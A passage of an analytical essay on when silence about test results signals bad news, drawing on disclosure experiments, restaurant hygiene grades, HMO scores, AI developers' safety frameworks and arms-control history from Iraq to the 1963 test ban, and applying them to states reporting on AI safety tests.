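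Uncertainty about whether a state has tested also makes a trusting receiver's mistake less serious. Suppose B ignores A's motives and always rates silence at 0.5. Every tested state below 0.5 then stays quiet. If all states have tested, the silent ones average 0.25 and B overrates them by 0.25. If only half have tested, the silent ones average 0.42 and the error falls to 0.08. The mistake seen in the laboratory is therefore most relevant when both the test and the model are well known.

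### Vague and complicated reports

A sender can also hide a bad result in a report that is true but hard to interpret. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) let senders be vague and found that senders profited by misleading less sophisticated receivers. For instance, a sender with a 2 might truthfully say that its number is between 2 and 5. A skeptical receiver will guess 2, but one who takes the statement at face value will guess 3.5.

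Requiring precise reports made the messages easier to interpret, but Deversi and colleagues found that fewer types of sender then disclosed. The secret-number game helps to explain why. If receivers guess 2.24 after silence, a sender with a 2 who must either report the exact number or stay silent will stay silent.

Senders also seem able to exploit complexity. Farina and Leccese cite an experiment by de Clippel and Rozen in which some senders strategically obscured evidence that receivers could otherwise have verified. A state could do the same in an AI test report, for example by changing the scoring method between models or averaging the score on one alarming task with the scores on fifty easy ones. B's experts might eventually find the alarming result, but its ministers are unlikely to read the report in enough detail to notice it.

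### From students to intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts are paid to be suspicious, so B should assume worse of silence than the students did. But B's assumption might still be inaccurate. The Harvard participants changed roles and had direct experience of hiding bad numbers, yet they were still too trusting as receivers. Experience with one kind of silence may also be hard to apply to another. Jin and colleagues cite work by Li and Schipper, whose participants had trouble using what they had learned in one game when the number of possible values changed. Similarly, an analyst who has spent twenty years on missile programs might not know what a missing AI sabotage test implies.

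The higher stakes should encourage governments to think harder. The Harvard test with tenfold payoffs is weak evidence on this, since a perfect guess still earned only $4.40. Students also lost the same amount for guessing one point too high or too low, but B may lose far more by trusting a dangerous model than by distrusting a safe one. B could therefore sensibly prepare for something worse than its best estimate. To A, this would look the same as excessive skepticism.

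Hostility probably has a similar effect. At New York University, 26 participants made an extra guess after a sender stayed silent, this time knowing that it couldn't affect another person's pay. These guesses were 0.21 higher on average than their earlier ones. This hints that they had been guessing low to punish silent senders, though with so few people the difference could easily have been chance. Rival governments have much more reason to resent each other than students playing anonymously do.

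Wishful thinking could have the opposite effect. A government that has staked its reputation on an agreement may not want to hear that its partner is hiding something, and its analysts will know this.

The simplicity of the laboratory's rules matters more than any of these differences. A student knew that the sender had a number, could report it without penalty and wanted a high guess. B may know none of this about A, so A's silence is often a less bad sign than a sender's silence in the laboratory, and an analyst who has learned to assume the worst could be badly wrong.

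Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that A has tested, and B rates silence at 0. Every tested state with a result above 0 will publish it, so the silent states will be almost entirely untested ones, which average 0.5, and B will underrate them by 0.5. If B instead rated silence at 0.5, the silent states would average 0.35, and B would overrate them by only 0.15. Assuming the worst leads more states to publish their results, so B may think the unfairness worthwhile. But it could lead B to break off talks with a state that has no result to hide.

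The students' mistakes were corrected mainly by feedback, and analysts get very little of it. They may wait years to learn why a state was silent, if they ever do. The cases they learn about are also a biased sample. A hidden bad result may come out through a leak or an accident, but hardly anyone leaks that a test never took place or that a secret result was reassuring. Analysts who learn only from such cases are likely to become more suspicious over time, even if they were already suspicious enough.

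The experiments are probably a better guide to B's politicians and voters than to its intelligence service. Politicians and voters have little training in the subject and, like the students without feedback, are unlikely to find out what a missing result was. If they have the final say on an agreement, A may be able to hide a bad result from them even though B's analysts suspect it.

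## What companies and researchers disclose when they may choose

Companies that sell food or health insurance face much the same choice as the senders in the laboratory. The better ones are usually more likely to publish their results, but disclosure is far from the complete unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

### Labels on salad dressing

Until 1994, American food companies could choose whether to put a nutrition label on most products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared salad dressings before and after the law made labels compulsory. Every low-fat dressing already had a label, while most of the fattier ones didn't. A disclosure threshold would produce roughly this pattern.

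The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and shoppers could not easily tell a moderately fatty one from a very fatty one. Once labels were compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost about 5 per cent of their sales, according to the Oklahoma Cooperative Extension Service's *A Market Evaluation of Salad Dressings*.

This doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive, because even if they had guessed the average fat content of unlabeled dressings correctly, they would have underestimated the fat in the fattiest ones. Likewise, in the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 0.2, B rates every silent state at 0.2, which is right on average but too high for a state at 0.02 and too low for one at 0.38. Compulsory reports would let B tell those two states apart, even if B had never been too trusting.

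### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County is a better comparison because it had compulsory and voluntary disclosure at the same time. In November 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to introduce hygiene grade cards. From January 1998 inspectors gave every restaurant they visited a card, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100. Each city in the county decided whether its restaurants had to display the card.

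In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital records for all of California, to estimate what changed under each rule.

| Change after the cards arrived | Display voluntary | Display compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Average hygiene score | Up 3.9% | Up 5.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | Down 13% | Down 20% |
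| Revenue of a restaurant with an A | Up 3.3% | Up 5.7% |
| Revenue of a restaurant with a B | No clear difference from an A | Up 0.7% |
| Revenue of a restaurant with a C | No clear difference from an A | Down 1% |

The hospital figures are more convincing evidence of cleaner kitchens than the inspection scores, which bunched at exactly 90 after the cards were introduced. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking small faults to give restaurants an A.

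Voluntary display seems to have achieved about two-thirds of what compulsory display did. But restaurants in the voluntary cities could see that display would probably become compulsory. The share of restaurants in cities with a compulsory rule rose from under 5 per cent in the first quarter of 1998 to 80 per cent by the end of the year. Some restaurants may have cleaned up in advance, so Jin and Leslie don't regard the result as strong evidence for or against unraveling. It may be better evidence of the effect of an expected duty, which could also matter for states negotiating a treaty.

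The revenue figures suggest why unraveling was weak in the voluntary cities. Customers there didn't noticeably punish a restaurant for a B or a C. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led people to think display was compulsory everywhere, so customers assumed a restaurant without a card was still awaiting inspection. A restaurant with a B could hide its card and pass for one that inspectors hadn't visited. This is the uncertain-testing problem, and it arose even though the county inspected every restaurant.

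### When the best stay silent

Maricopa County in Arizona has tried a purely voluntary system. Since October 2011, an inspector who arrives unannounced has asked the manager whether to publish the grade, and the manager has to answer before the inspection begins. Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied about 65,000 of these decisions in *Incomplete Disclosure* (2016). Managers agreed to publish 58 per cent of the time. The rate was 66 per cent for inspections that earned an A, 49 per cent for a B and 30 per cent for a C or D.

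Among the restaurants that refused, 49 per cent would have received an A. These figures imply that about 60 per cent of all inspections earned an A, so learning that a restaurant had refused should have lowered a diner's estimate of its chance of an A only from about 60 to 49 per cent. A diner who applied the unraveling argument and assumed a D would nearly always have been wrong.

Having to choose in advance may have discouraged some managers from disclosing their grades, although they could often predict the outcome. A restaurant that had earned an A at its previous inspection had a 73 per cent chance of earning another. The county also put the details of every inspection online whatever the manager decided, so a diner could work out a hidden grade with one more click and some arithmetic. Restaurants therefore had less to gain from either disclosing or hiding their grades.

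The cleanest restaurants with an A published their grades 60 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the weaker ones with an A. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is countersignaling, in which a sender shows its quality by not bothering to prove it. A restaurant with excellent customer reviews may feel that displaying an A would only group it with merely good restaurants that are eager to show theirs. Among restaurants with an A, but not among the others, those with better reviews and better past inspections were less likely to publish.

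Countersignaling requires readers to have other favorable evidence about the sender. A country whose models outsiders had used safely for years might skip a routine report and lose little. Skipping it would be risky for a state whose models B had never been able to examine.

### Health plans that stop publishing

American health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are insurers that generally pay only for care from their own network of doctors. Customers find it hard to judge an HMO's quality. In the 1990s, their main independent source of information was the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit that accredited HMOs and published standard scores, such as the share of children with complete vaccinations.

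In *Competition and disclosure incentives* (2005), Jin found that only 36 per cent of HMOs had applied for accreditation by the end of 1998, and about 30 per cent released scores each year from 1996 to 1998. An application cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. These costs probably deterred small HMOs more than large ones, since the 36 per cent that applied covered 69 per cent of HMO patients. But NCQA charged nothing to take part in the scores, and even fewer HMOs released those.

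In counties with more HMOs, at least one HMO was more likely to disclose, and the first did so earlier, but a smaller share disclosed overall. Jin attributes this to HMOs using disclosure to stand out from competitors, which works less well when competitors disclose too. The finding is a correlation, and it contrasts with the Nottingham experiment, in which competing senders disclosed more. Jin's finding still suggests that if one AI developer or state starts publishing test results, others may not follow.

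HMOs could also have a reason to hide good scores. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, points out that a reputation for good care may attract people with high health risks, who are expensive to insure.

Low quality scores seem to have been the main reason HMOs stopped publishing them. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) followed the 329 HMOs that published scores in 1997. The next year, 161 of them stopped. The odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for HMOs in the bottom third for quality as for those in the top third. Among the HMOs that published in 1998, the odds of stopping the following year were 5.7 times as high for the bottom third as for the top third.

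The cost of collecting data can't explain most of these withdrawals, because just over half of the HMOs that stopped publishing still sent their scores to NCQA. The number of HMOs publishing stayed fairly steady, since new ones replaced those that left. As McCormick and colleagues point out, average published scores could therefore have risen while care stayed the same or got worse.

B should therefore follow each state's reports over time instead of counting how many states report. If A has published a result every year and then stops, B knows that A can run the test and used to find publishing the result worthwhile. This rules out some of the innocent explanations that could account for the silence of a state that has never published anything. A might still have stopped because the result had become militarily sensitive, but B has more reason to be suspicious.

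### Clinical trials and the limits of a legal duty

A law that requires disclosure may not produce it. In the United States, sponsors of many clinical trials must post their results on a public register, generally within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them (63.8 per cent), including 1,722 (40.9 per cent of the total) on time. DeVito and colleagues thought a lack of enforcement was the likely reason for the missing and late results.

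These figures count missing reports, but they don't show whether the missing results were worse than the others. Companies were much more likely to comply than universities and other sponsors outside industry and government, even though a drug company may lose a great deal of money from a bad result. Sponsors that ran many trials also complied much more often than those that ran few. Some reports were therefore probably missing because sponsors lacked staff or attention, rather than because they wanted to hide something. A treaty that treated every late report as an admission of danger would punish some states for poor administration.

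Sponsors have to list a trial on the register before any results are due, so outsiders can count the results that are missing. AI developers have no comparable public list of the safety tests they have started. In the models of selective testing, a sender can hide a lot when readers don't know how many tests were run.

### What AI developers publish

Most of what a government could tell a rival about AI safety would come from company tests. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that developers' transparency, as measured by the Foundation Model Transparency Index, declined after an initial improvement. The index scores developers on how much they reveal about their models, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect changes in the index's questions and in the companies it covers.

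The 2025 scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so technical difficulty can't be the only reason for low scores. The index's researchers suggest that the leading AI companies score in the middle because a very low score would hurt their reputation, while nobody rewards them for a very high one. In the theory's terms, readers notice complete silence but, much like the students in Maryland, pay little attention to how much a partial report leaves out.

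Disclosure is similarly unrewarded among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded ones. Of these, 99.6 per cent had a model card, a document describing the model, and 75.2 per cent had fields specifically about safety. But many cards gave only general warnings, such as that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested it. A developer can write such a warning without running a test, so it is closer to cheap talk than to verifiable disclosure.

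Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related terms in each card and found no more of them in the cards of popular models than in those of less popular ones. The count is a crude measure, but it suggests that users weren't choosing models for their safety information. The number of terms depended mainly on the developer. Meta and Google generally included more than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

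### Promises about future tests

Many leading developers also publish a safety framework, a policy setting out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks don't include results, but readers can use them to work out which results should exist. If a company has promised to run a test before every release and no result appears, readers have more reason to be suspicious.

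Most of the promises in companies' safety frameworks are too vague to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

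Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unfair to compare a young industry with aviation. But they also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 per cent. At least one developer had therefore accepted each of those practices. The others may have avoided firm commitments because critics could check them, and because a company gets most of the credit for having a framework even if its commitments are vague.

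Companies can also change a promise after making it. Zhu examined twelve revisions of the frameworks by the seven developers that had published more than one version. Zhu looked for material changes, which altered what a commitment required, such as its scope or the result that triggers it, and checked whether the company disclosed each one in its own account of the revision. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

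The eight revisions for which the company had published an account contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. The account fully identified 36 per cent of them. For another 34 per cent, it mentioned the kind of commitment but not what had happened to it, and for 30 per cent it gave no indication. Zhu's main measure combines the last two groups.

| What happened to the commitment | Number of changes | Share that the company's account didn't fully identify |
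|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% |
| Added | 151 | 62% |

Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that sped up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The revised threshold gave no figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

One explanation Zhu considers is that the people who write these summaries describe the changes they had in mind and miss the rest, but that wouldn't explain why they miss more of the weakenings. The other is that organizations tend to tell outsiders what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new rules. Zhu and language models did all the coding, with no second human coder. The models often disagreed with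 Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between weakenings and strengthenings.

None of these changes was strictly secret, because readers could compare the two texts. A company therefore benefits from omitting a change mainly when readers rely on its summary. For five of its seven revisions, Anthropic has spared readers the comparison by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. It didn't do so for its largest revision, which had 86 material changes, and its account of that revision failed to fully identify 58 of them.

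California law and the EU's code of practice now require companies to explain revisions to their policies, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Companies left changes unmentioned no less often in the five revisions completed after the California law took effect in January 2026 (67 per cent) than in the three completed before it (60 per cent), though eight revisions are too few to judge the law. A government analyst can compare two versions of a policy in a few days at most, so B should do that itself and be wary if A's official report quotes only a company's summary.

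## How states have reported on themselves in arms control, health and human rights

Governments can also edit old documents before resubmitting them. In December 2002 Iraq gave UN weapons inspectors a paper it had first submitted in 1999, but left out a table listing imports of about 650 kg of growth medium, a nutrient for bacteria. The inspectors thought the omission was deliberate because the pages had been renumbered. That was enough medium to produce about 5,000 liters of concentrated anthrax. Investigators later found no stocks of biological weapons in Iraq.

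### Iraq's missing proof

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. In November 2002 the Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* gave Iraq 30 days to submit a complete declaration and warned it against omissions. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on time. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Council in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) that most of the pages were reprints and that the declaration left old questions open. For example, Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

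The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. But no inspectors had been present, and Iraq told Blix that it had destroyed all the documents on its biological program along with the weapons. It was therefore a sender that could no longer prove its good news. A state that privately deleted a dangerous AI model and its test logs would have the same problem. It would do better to invite witnesses first, although they couldn't be sure that no copy survived.

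In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that a court might acquit a person accused of having illegal weapons if evidence was lacking, but that a state which had used such weapons needed to supply solid evidence that they were gone. Without that evidence, inspectors could conclude only that they had no assurance either way, and Blix didn't treat the gaps as proof of guilt. By 8 January they had carried out 150 inspections without finding a "smoking gun". The American government was harsher, calling the declaration a failed test and a further breach of Iraq's obligations in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

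American intelligence agencies had already concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry, found that they were wrong on all three. The analysts had begun with a reasonable suspicion, based on Iraq's past deceptions, but it became a presumption. When Iraq said that some aluminum tubes were for rockets, they took this as a cover story for a nuclear program. Because they treated denials as further evidence of concealment, almost nothing Iraq could say would have helped its case.

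The analysts were so suspicious partly because they had underestimated Iraq before. Before the Gulf War they had thought it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and afterwards they discovered it had been much closer. No similar discovery could show them that their later suspicions were unfounded.

Senior American officials also misread why Iraq obstructed inspections. They thought it was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also fear for the regime's security. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, where they could have learned about his security arrangements, and to question staff of the security office that both hid weapons programs and guarded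 him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

Missing such a motive can lead to a large error. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A has banned weapons, and that an armed A would keep inspectors out of a palace 90 per cent of the time. If B thinks an unarmed A would keep them out only 10 per cent of the time, a blocked visit raises its estimate that A is armed to 97 per cent. If B realizes that an unarmed A fears a coup and would block the visit 80 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 82 per cent.

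Even a frank report might not have helped Iraq much. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), further revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's 2002 declaration contained some admissions, including illegal imports of missile engines, but these gained it little visible credit on the more serious questions. Saddam's subordinates added to the problem by acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to a Belfer Center notice for a seminar on the same research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

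Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors as a way to build confidence. South Africa wanted to be believed and had no comparable record of deceiving inspectors, so its openness isn't a fair measure of what Iraq could have achieved by 2002. Its example still suggests that a state should start keeping proof when it disarms, before anyone accuses it of lying.

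### Three inspections or seven

A state may resist scrutiny even when it has no violation to hide. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites.

Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the early numbers came from the American demand for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections. The Americans thought there might be 100, which meant 20. Dean later suggested eight to ten, partly because of progress in detection research. By April 1963 the Western demand was down to seven, according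 to a letter from President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections.

Dean's account slightly complicates Daley's view that the dispute was about how much doubt to tolerate, because the first American figures followed from a rule. The choice of one event in five was itself a judgment, though. The difference between three and seven inspections still had practical consequences. Suppose there are 60 unexplained earthquakes in a year, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a nuclear test when they visit one.

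| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 7 | 11% | 45% |
| 12 | 20% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 85% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, though they might also have missed a well-hidden test. Dean also objected that the Americans would always want to keep one inspection in reserve, so a small quota of two or three would amount to only one.

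The Soviet government saw each extra inspection as a chance to spy. It had withdrawn its offer altogether in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In a 1963 message for the president's brother Robert, the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs called two or three inspections a "substantial maximum" and insisted that each country could already detect the other's explosions from its own territory. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors traveled to a site. He acknowledged that a suspicious event might occur at a sensitive military installation, but hoped the two sides could agree on how to handle that.

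Poor communication made the disagreement over inspections worse. Khrushchev thought Dean had told a Soviet minister that Washington might accept two to four inspections, but Dean denied saying so. A Soviet official told an American editor visiting Moscow that one of Kennedy's advisers had also said two or three would be enough. Rusk recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy turned down their offer. Moscow may therefore have seen seven inspections as a new demand, although Washington saw that number as a concession.

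The 1963 message also includes a clear case of a state withholding good news. The Soviet Union was removing troops from Cuba, and the ministry wrote that several times more had left than American newspapers were reporting. It had not given Washington the number because the Americans would have presented this as the Soviet Union accounting to them for its actions. Looking submissive can therefore be a disclosure cost, even when the information would reassure a rival and reveal no military secret. Rival AI powers that see themselves as equals may be just as reluctant to appear to answer to each other.

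The three governments settled for a ban that each could check for itself. The treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that had required inspections.

### When the secret is weakness

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to how easily outsiders could monitor each. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and British admirals were confident they would hear about a new one. Aircraft were harder to count because a factory making civilian planes could soon switch to bombers, so limiting them would have required inspectors.

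Britain opposed arms inspections, which would have revealed little except how poorly prepared it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks were dangerously low and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers also worried about France, which Britain had promised to help defend against Germany. If inspectors exposed the shortages, France would see that the promise was worth very little. Other states therefore shouldn't assume that a state which refuses inspection is stronger or more dangerous than it looks. A government might similarly withhold AI test results because its models are embarrassingly far behind.

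Better technology later made some limits possible without inspectors. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but reached agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to the development of spy satellites, which could watch missiles in fixed silos but couldn't reliably follow smaller ones on mobile launchers.

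For intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would learn too much. The two countries agreed on a narrower solution in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Americans proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This arrangement is the closest historical equivalent to proving a narrow claim about an AI model. Negotiators accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

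Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much harm inspections would do. They came to believe that their generals objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. A laboratory or ministry that asks its government to keep AI test results secret may likewise be protecting its own reputation, and political leaders would need independent advice to find out whether it is.

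States have often accepted much weaker checks. *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, some of which rely on little more than self-reporting. Its author, Vaynman, argues that states tend to accept weaker checks when they had expected each other to cooperate and have become less sure, while states that had expected cheating will risk an agreement only with close monitoring. If so, a self-reporting treaty may have a good record mainly because its members had little wish to cheat, and rivals in AI couldn't expect the same record by copying its reporting rules.

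### A false account of an anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected that a military laboratory in the city had released spores into the air. An accident at a weapons laboratory would have been evidence of a serious violation, because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons.

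The secret started to come out fairly quickly. After British and West German newspapers reported the deaths, American intelligence officers went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory, and signs that the defense minister had visited the city. This evidence was suggestive but didn't prove how the victims had become infected.

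The false account was detailed enough to persuade some good scientists. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who investigated the outbreak, at first called the account "plausible" because the evidence the Soviets supplied was consistent with infected animal feed, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak.

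Meselson's team then visited the city and found much stronger evidence. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where the victims had lived and worked in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak, and animals had died farther along the same line. Bad meat was very unlikely to have produced that pattern. A former senior weapons program official told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

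The Soviet account was cheap talk. It failed to convince the US government, but it kept the matter in doubt for 13 years. By then the government that had lied no longer existed, so it couldn't be punished. A false report on an AI model might need to keep the truth in doubt for only a year or two before the model was obsolete.

### Annual reports that few people miss

In 1986, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce such suspicions. The forms now cover high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual outbreaks, past weapons programs and vaccine factories. A state with nothing to add can say so on the form. Governments regard the duty as politically rather than legally binding, and nobody checks the answers.

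The Soviet Union submitted reports under the Biological Weapons Convention from the first exchange in 1987, while it was running a huge secret weapons program. The reports did little to expose that program. Russia acknowledged in its 1992 report that an offensive program had existed, after political change at home had made the admission possible.

In most years since 1987, fewer than half of the Convention's members have sent a report. Many of the others were small countries with few relevant laboratories and too few officials to fill in the forms. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of a weapons program, and other governments have rarely treated it as a sign of one. This resembles the uncertain-testing model, but with many more innocent states among the silent ones. Because other governments rarely react, a state with something to hide can also stay silent at little risk.

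A stronger system would have to distinguish weapons work from ordinary industry, which can look physically similar. Daley gives the example of a fermenter that could make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon in a building full of commercial secrets. Negotiations over an inspection system failed partly because of disputes about those secrets, defensive research and export controls. AI companies would probably raise similar objections.

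### Reporting an outbreak

Disease outbreaks are closer to AI incidents because other countries may need a warning within days. Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. To decide, the government answers four questions, and it must report the event if the answer to any two is yes. One question is whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade, so the prospect of being punished for an outbreak formally counts as a reason to report it.

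The prospect of travel bans gives governments an obvious reason to keep quiet about outbreaks. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations tell governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions but carry no real penalty for imposing them. Officials elsewhere could see that South Africa's openness had hurt it.

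A study of African countries' meningitis reports to WHO between 1966 and 2002 suggests that such incentives matter (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014, *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*). After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements from 1988. Fewer countries then reported cases, especially among those that had previously reported few cases. From 1996, countries that reported an outbreak could get vaccines through a new international scheme, and reporting rose among countries that had not reported before. The number of actual cases and countries' ability to detect them were also changing, so the study can't completely isolate the effect of the incentives.

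Outside help could make a state more willing to report an outbreak. Suppose state A would lose 10 units from travel bans if it reported, but would receive help worth 4. If it hid the outbreak and others discovered it, A would lose 12 and get no help. Reporting then leaves A with a loss of 6, so it does better by hiding the outbreak unless the probability of exposure is above 50 per cent. If the help is worth 8, A loses only 2 by reporting, and a 17 per cent probability of exposure is enough to make reporting the better choice. An AI agreement could similarly offer technical assistance to a state that reports a dangerous fault, though states may not want a rival's engineers near their best models.

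WHO can also act on newspaper stories, messages from doctors and other unofficial sources, and can ask a government to confirm or deny them. This power was a response to SARS, a lung disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. Officials concealed cases in Beijing until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, exposed them in April 2003. The health minister and the city's mayor then lost their posts. A government gains less by delaying its report of an outbreak when outsiders are likely to learn about it from patients. When an unreleased AI model fails a laboratory test, there is no group like patients from whom outsiders are likely to learn about the failure.

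### Reports on torture

Human rights treaties require governments to report on their own abuses. Members of the UN Convention against Torture have to report a year after joining and every four years after that. A committee of independent experts questions each government in public and publishes its criticisms. The committee can't inspect a country under this procedure or fine a government that lies. Many reports arrive years late.

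Even so, the process may do some good. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) compiled data on states' reports to the committee and found that taking part in the process was associated with less torture later. This would be hard to explain if the committee were the only reader, since it has little power and governments have good reason to make themselves look good.

Creamer and Simmons think the important readers of a report are in the country that wrote it. The report gives campaigners there a date to plan around and an official text to argue with. They can send the committee their own account, known as a shadow report, and then use the committee's criticisms to press for new laws. Creamer and Simmons cite shadow reports, press coverage and legislative activity as evidence. However, governments that were already trying to stop torture may have been more willing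 to report, and statistical controls can't entirely rule this out.

A regular duty to report on AI safety could likewise help researchers and journalists put pressure on their own government, even if its rivals didn't believe the reports. It would achieve much less in a country where publishing a shadow report could lead to prison. So B might learn more from reports by states with active domestic critics, and should also look for what those critics have written.

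### Where silence was costly and where it became routine

| Case | What was missing | What followed | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2002 | Proof that it had destroyed its weapons | The United States assumed the worst | The sender can't prove good news |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Wider access for inspectors | A treaty that left out underground tests | Transparency-security tradeoff |
| Britain between the wars | Access to depleted stocks | No limits on armies or aircraft | Disclosure cost, with an ally also watching |
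| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | The military cause | Suspicion, then an admission 13 years later | Cheap talk with late exposure |
| Biological weapons forms | Many states' annual reports | Usually nothing | Many innocent reasons for silence |
| Disease outbreaks | Early or embarrassing cases | WHO may ask about unofficial reports | Disclosure cost with a high chance of leaks |
| Torture reports | Abuses, and many reports that were due | Criticism from experts and campaigners | Several audiences |

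Silence harmed a state most when it had a record of deception and powerful governments had singled it out with specific questions. Silence became routine when a large group of states had to submit the same general report, many failed to, and nobody was responsible for following up. In an AI treaty with only two or three leading members, it would be easier to keep silence from becoming routine, because each missing report would stand out. But one member could also more easily come to treat every gap in another's reporting as proof of guilt.

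AI also gives outsiders fewer physical clues. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, and anthrax spores infected people downwind. A failed safety test may leave only a file on a server. B may know from A's data centers that A has probably built a powerful model, and suspect that A has tested it, but have no sign of the result.

Verification methods for AI would have to develop much faster than those for nuclear weapons did. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing techniques that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty. Daley doubts there is that much time for AI. A limit on the computing power used in training could also become outdated while governments were still learning to verify it, because newer reasoning models can gain abilities through more computation after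 training.

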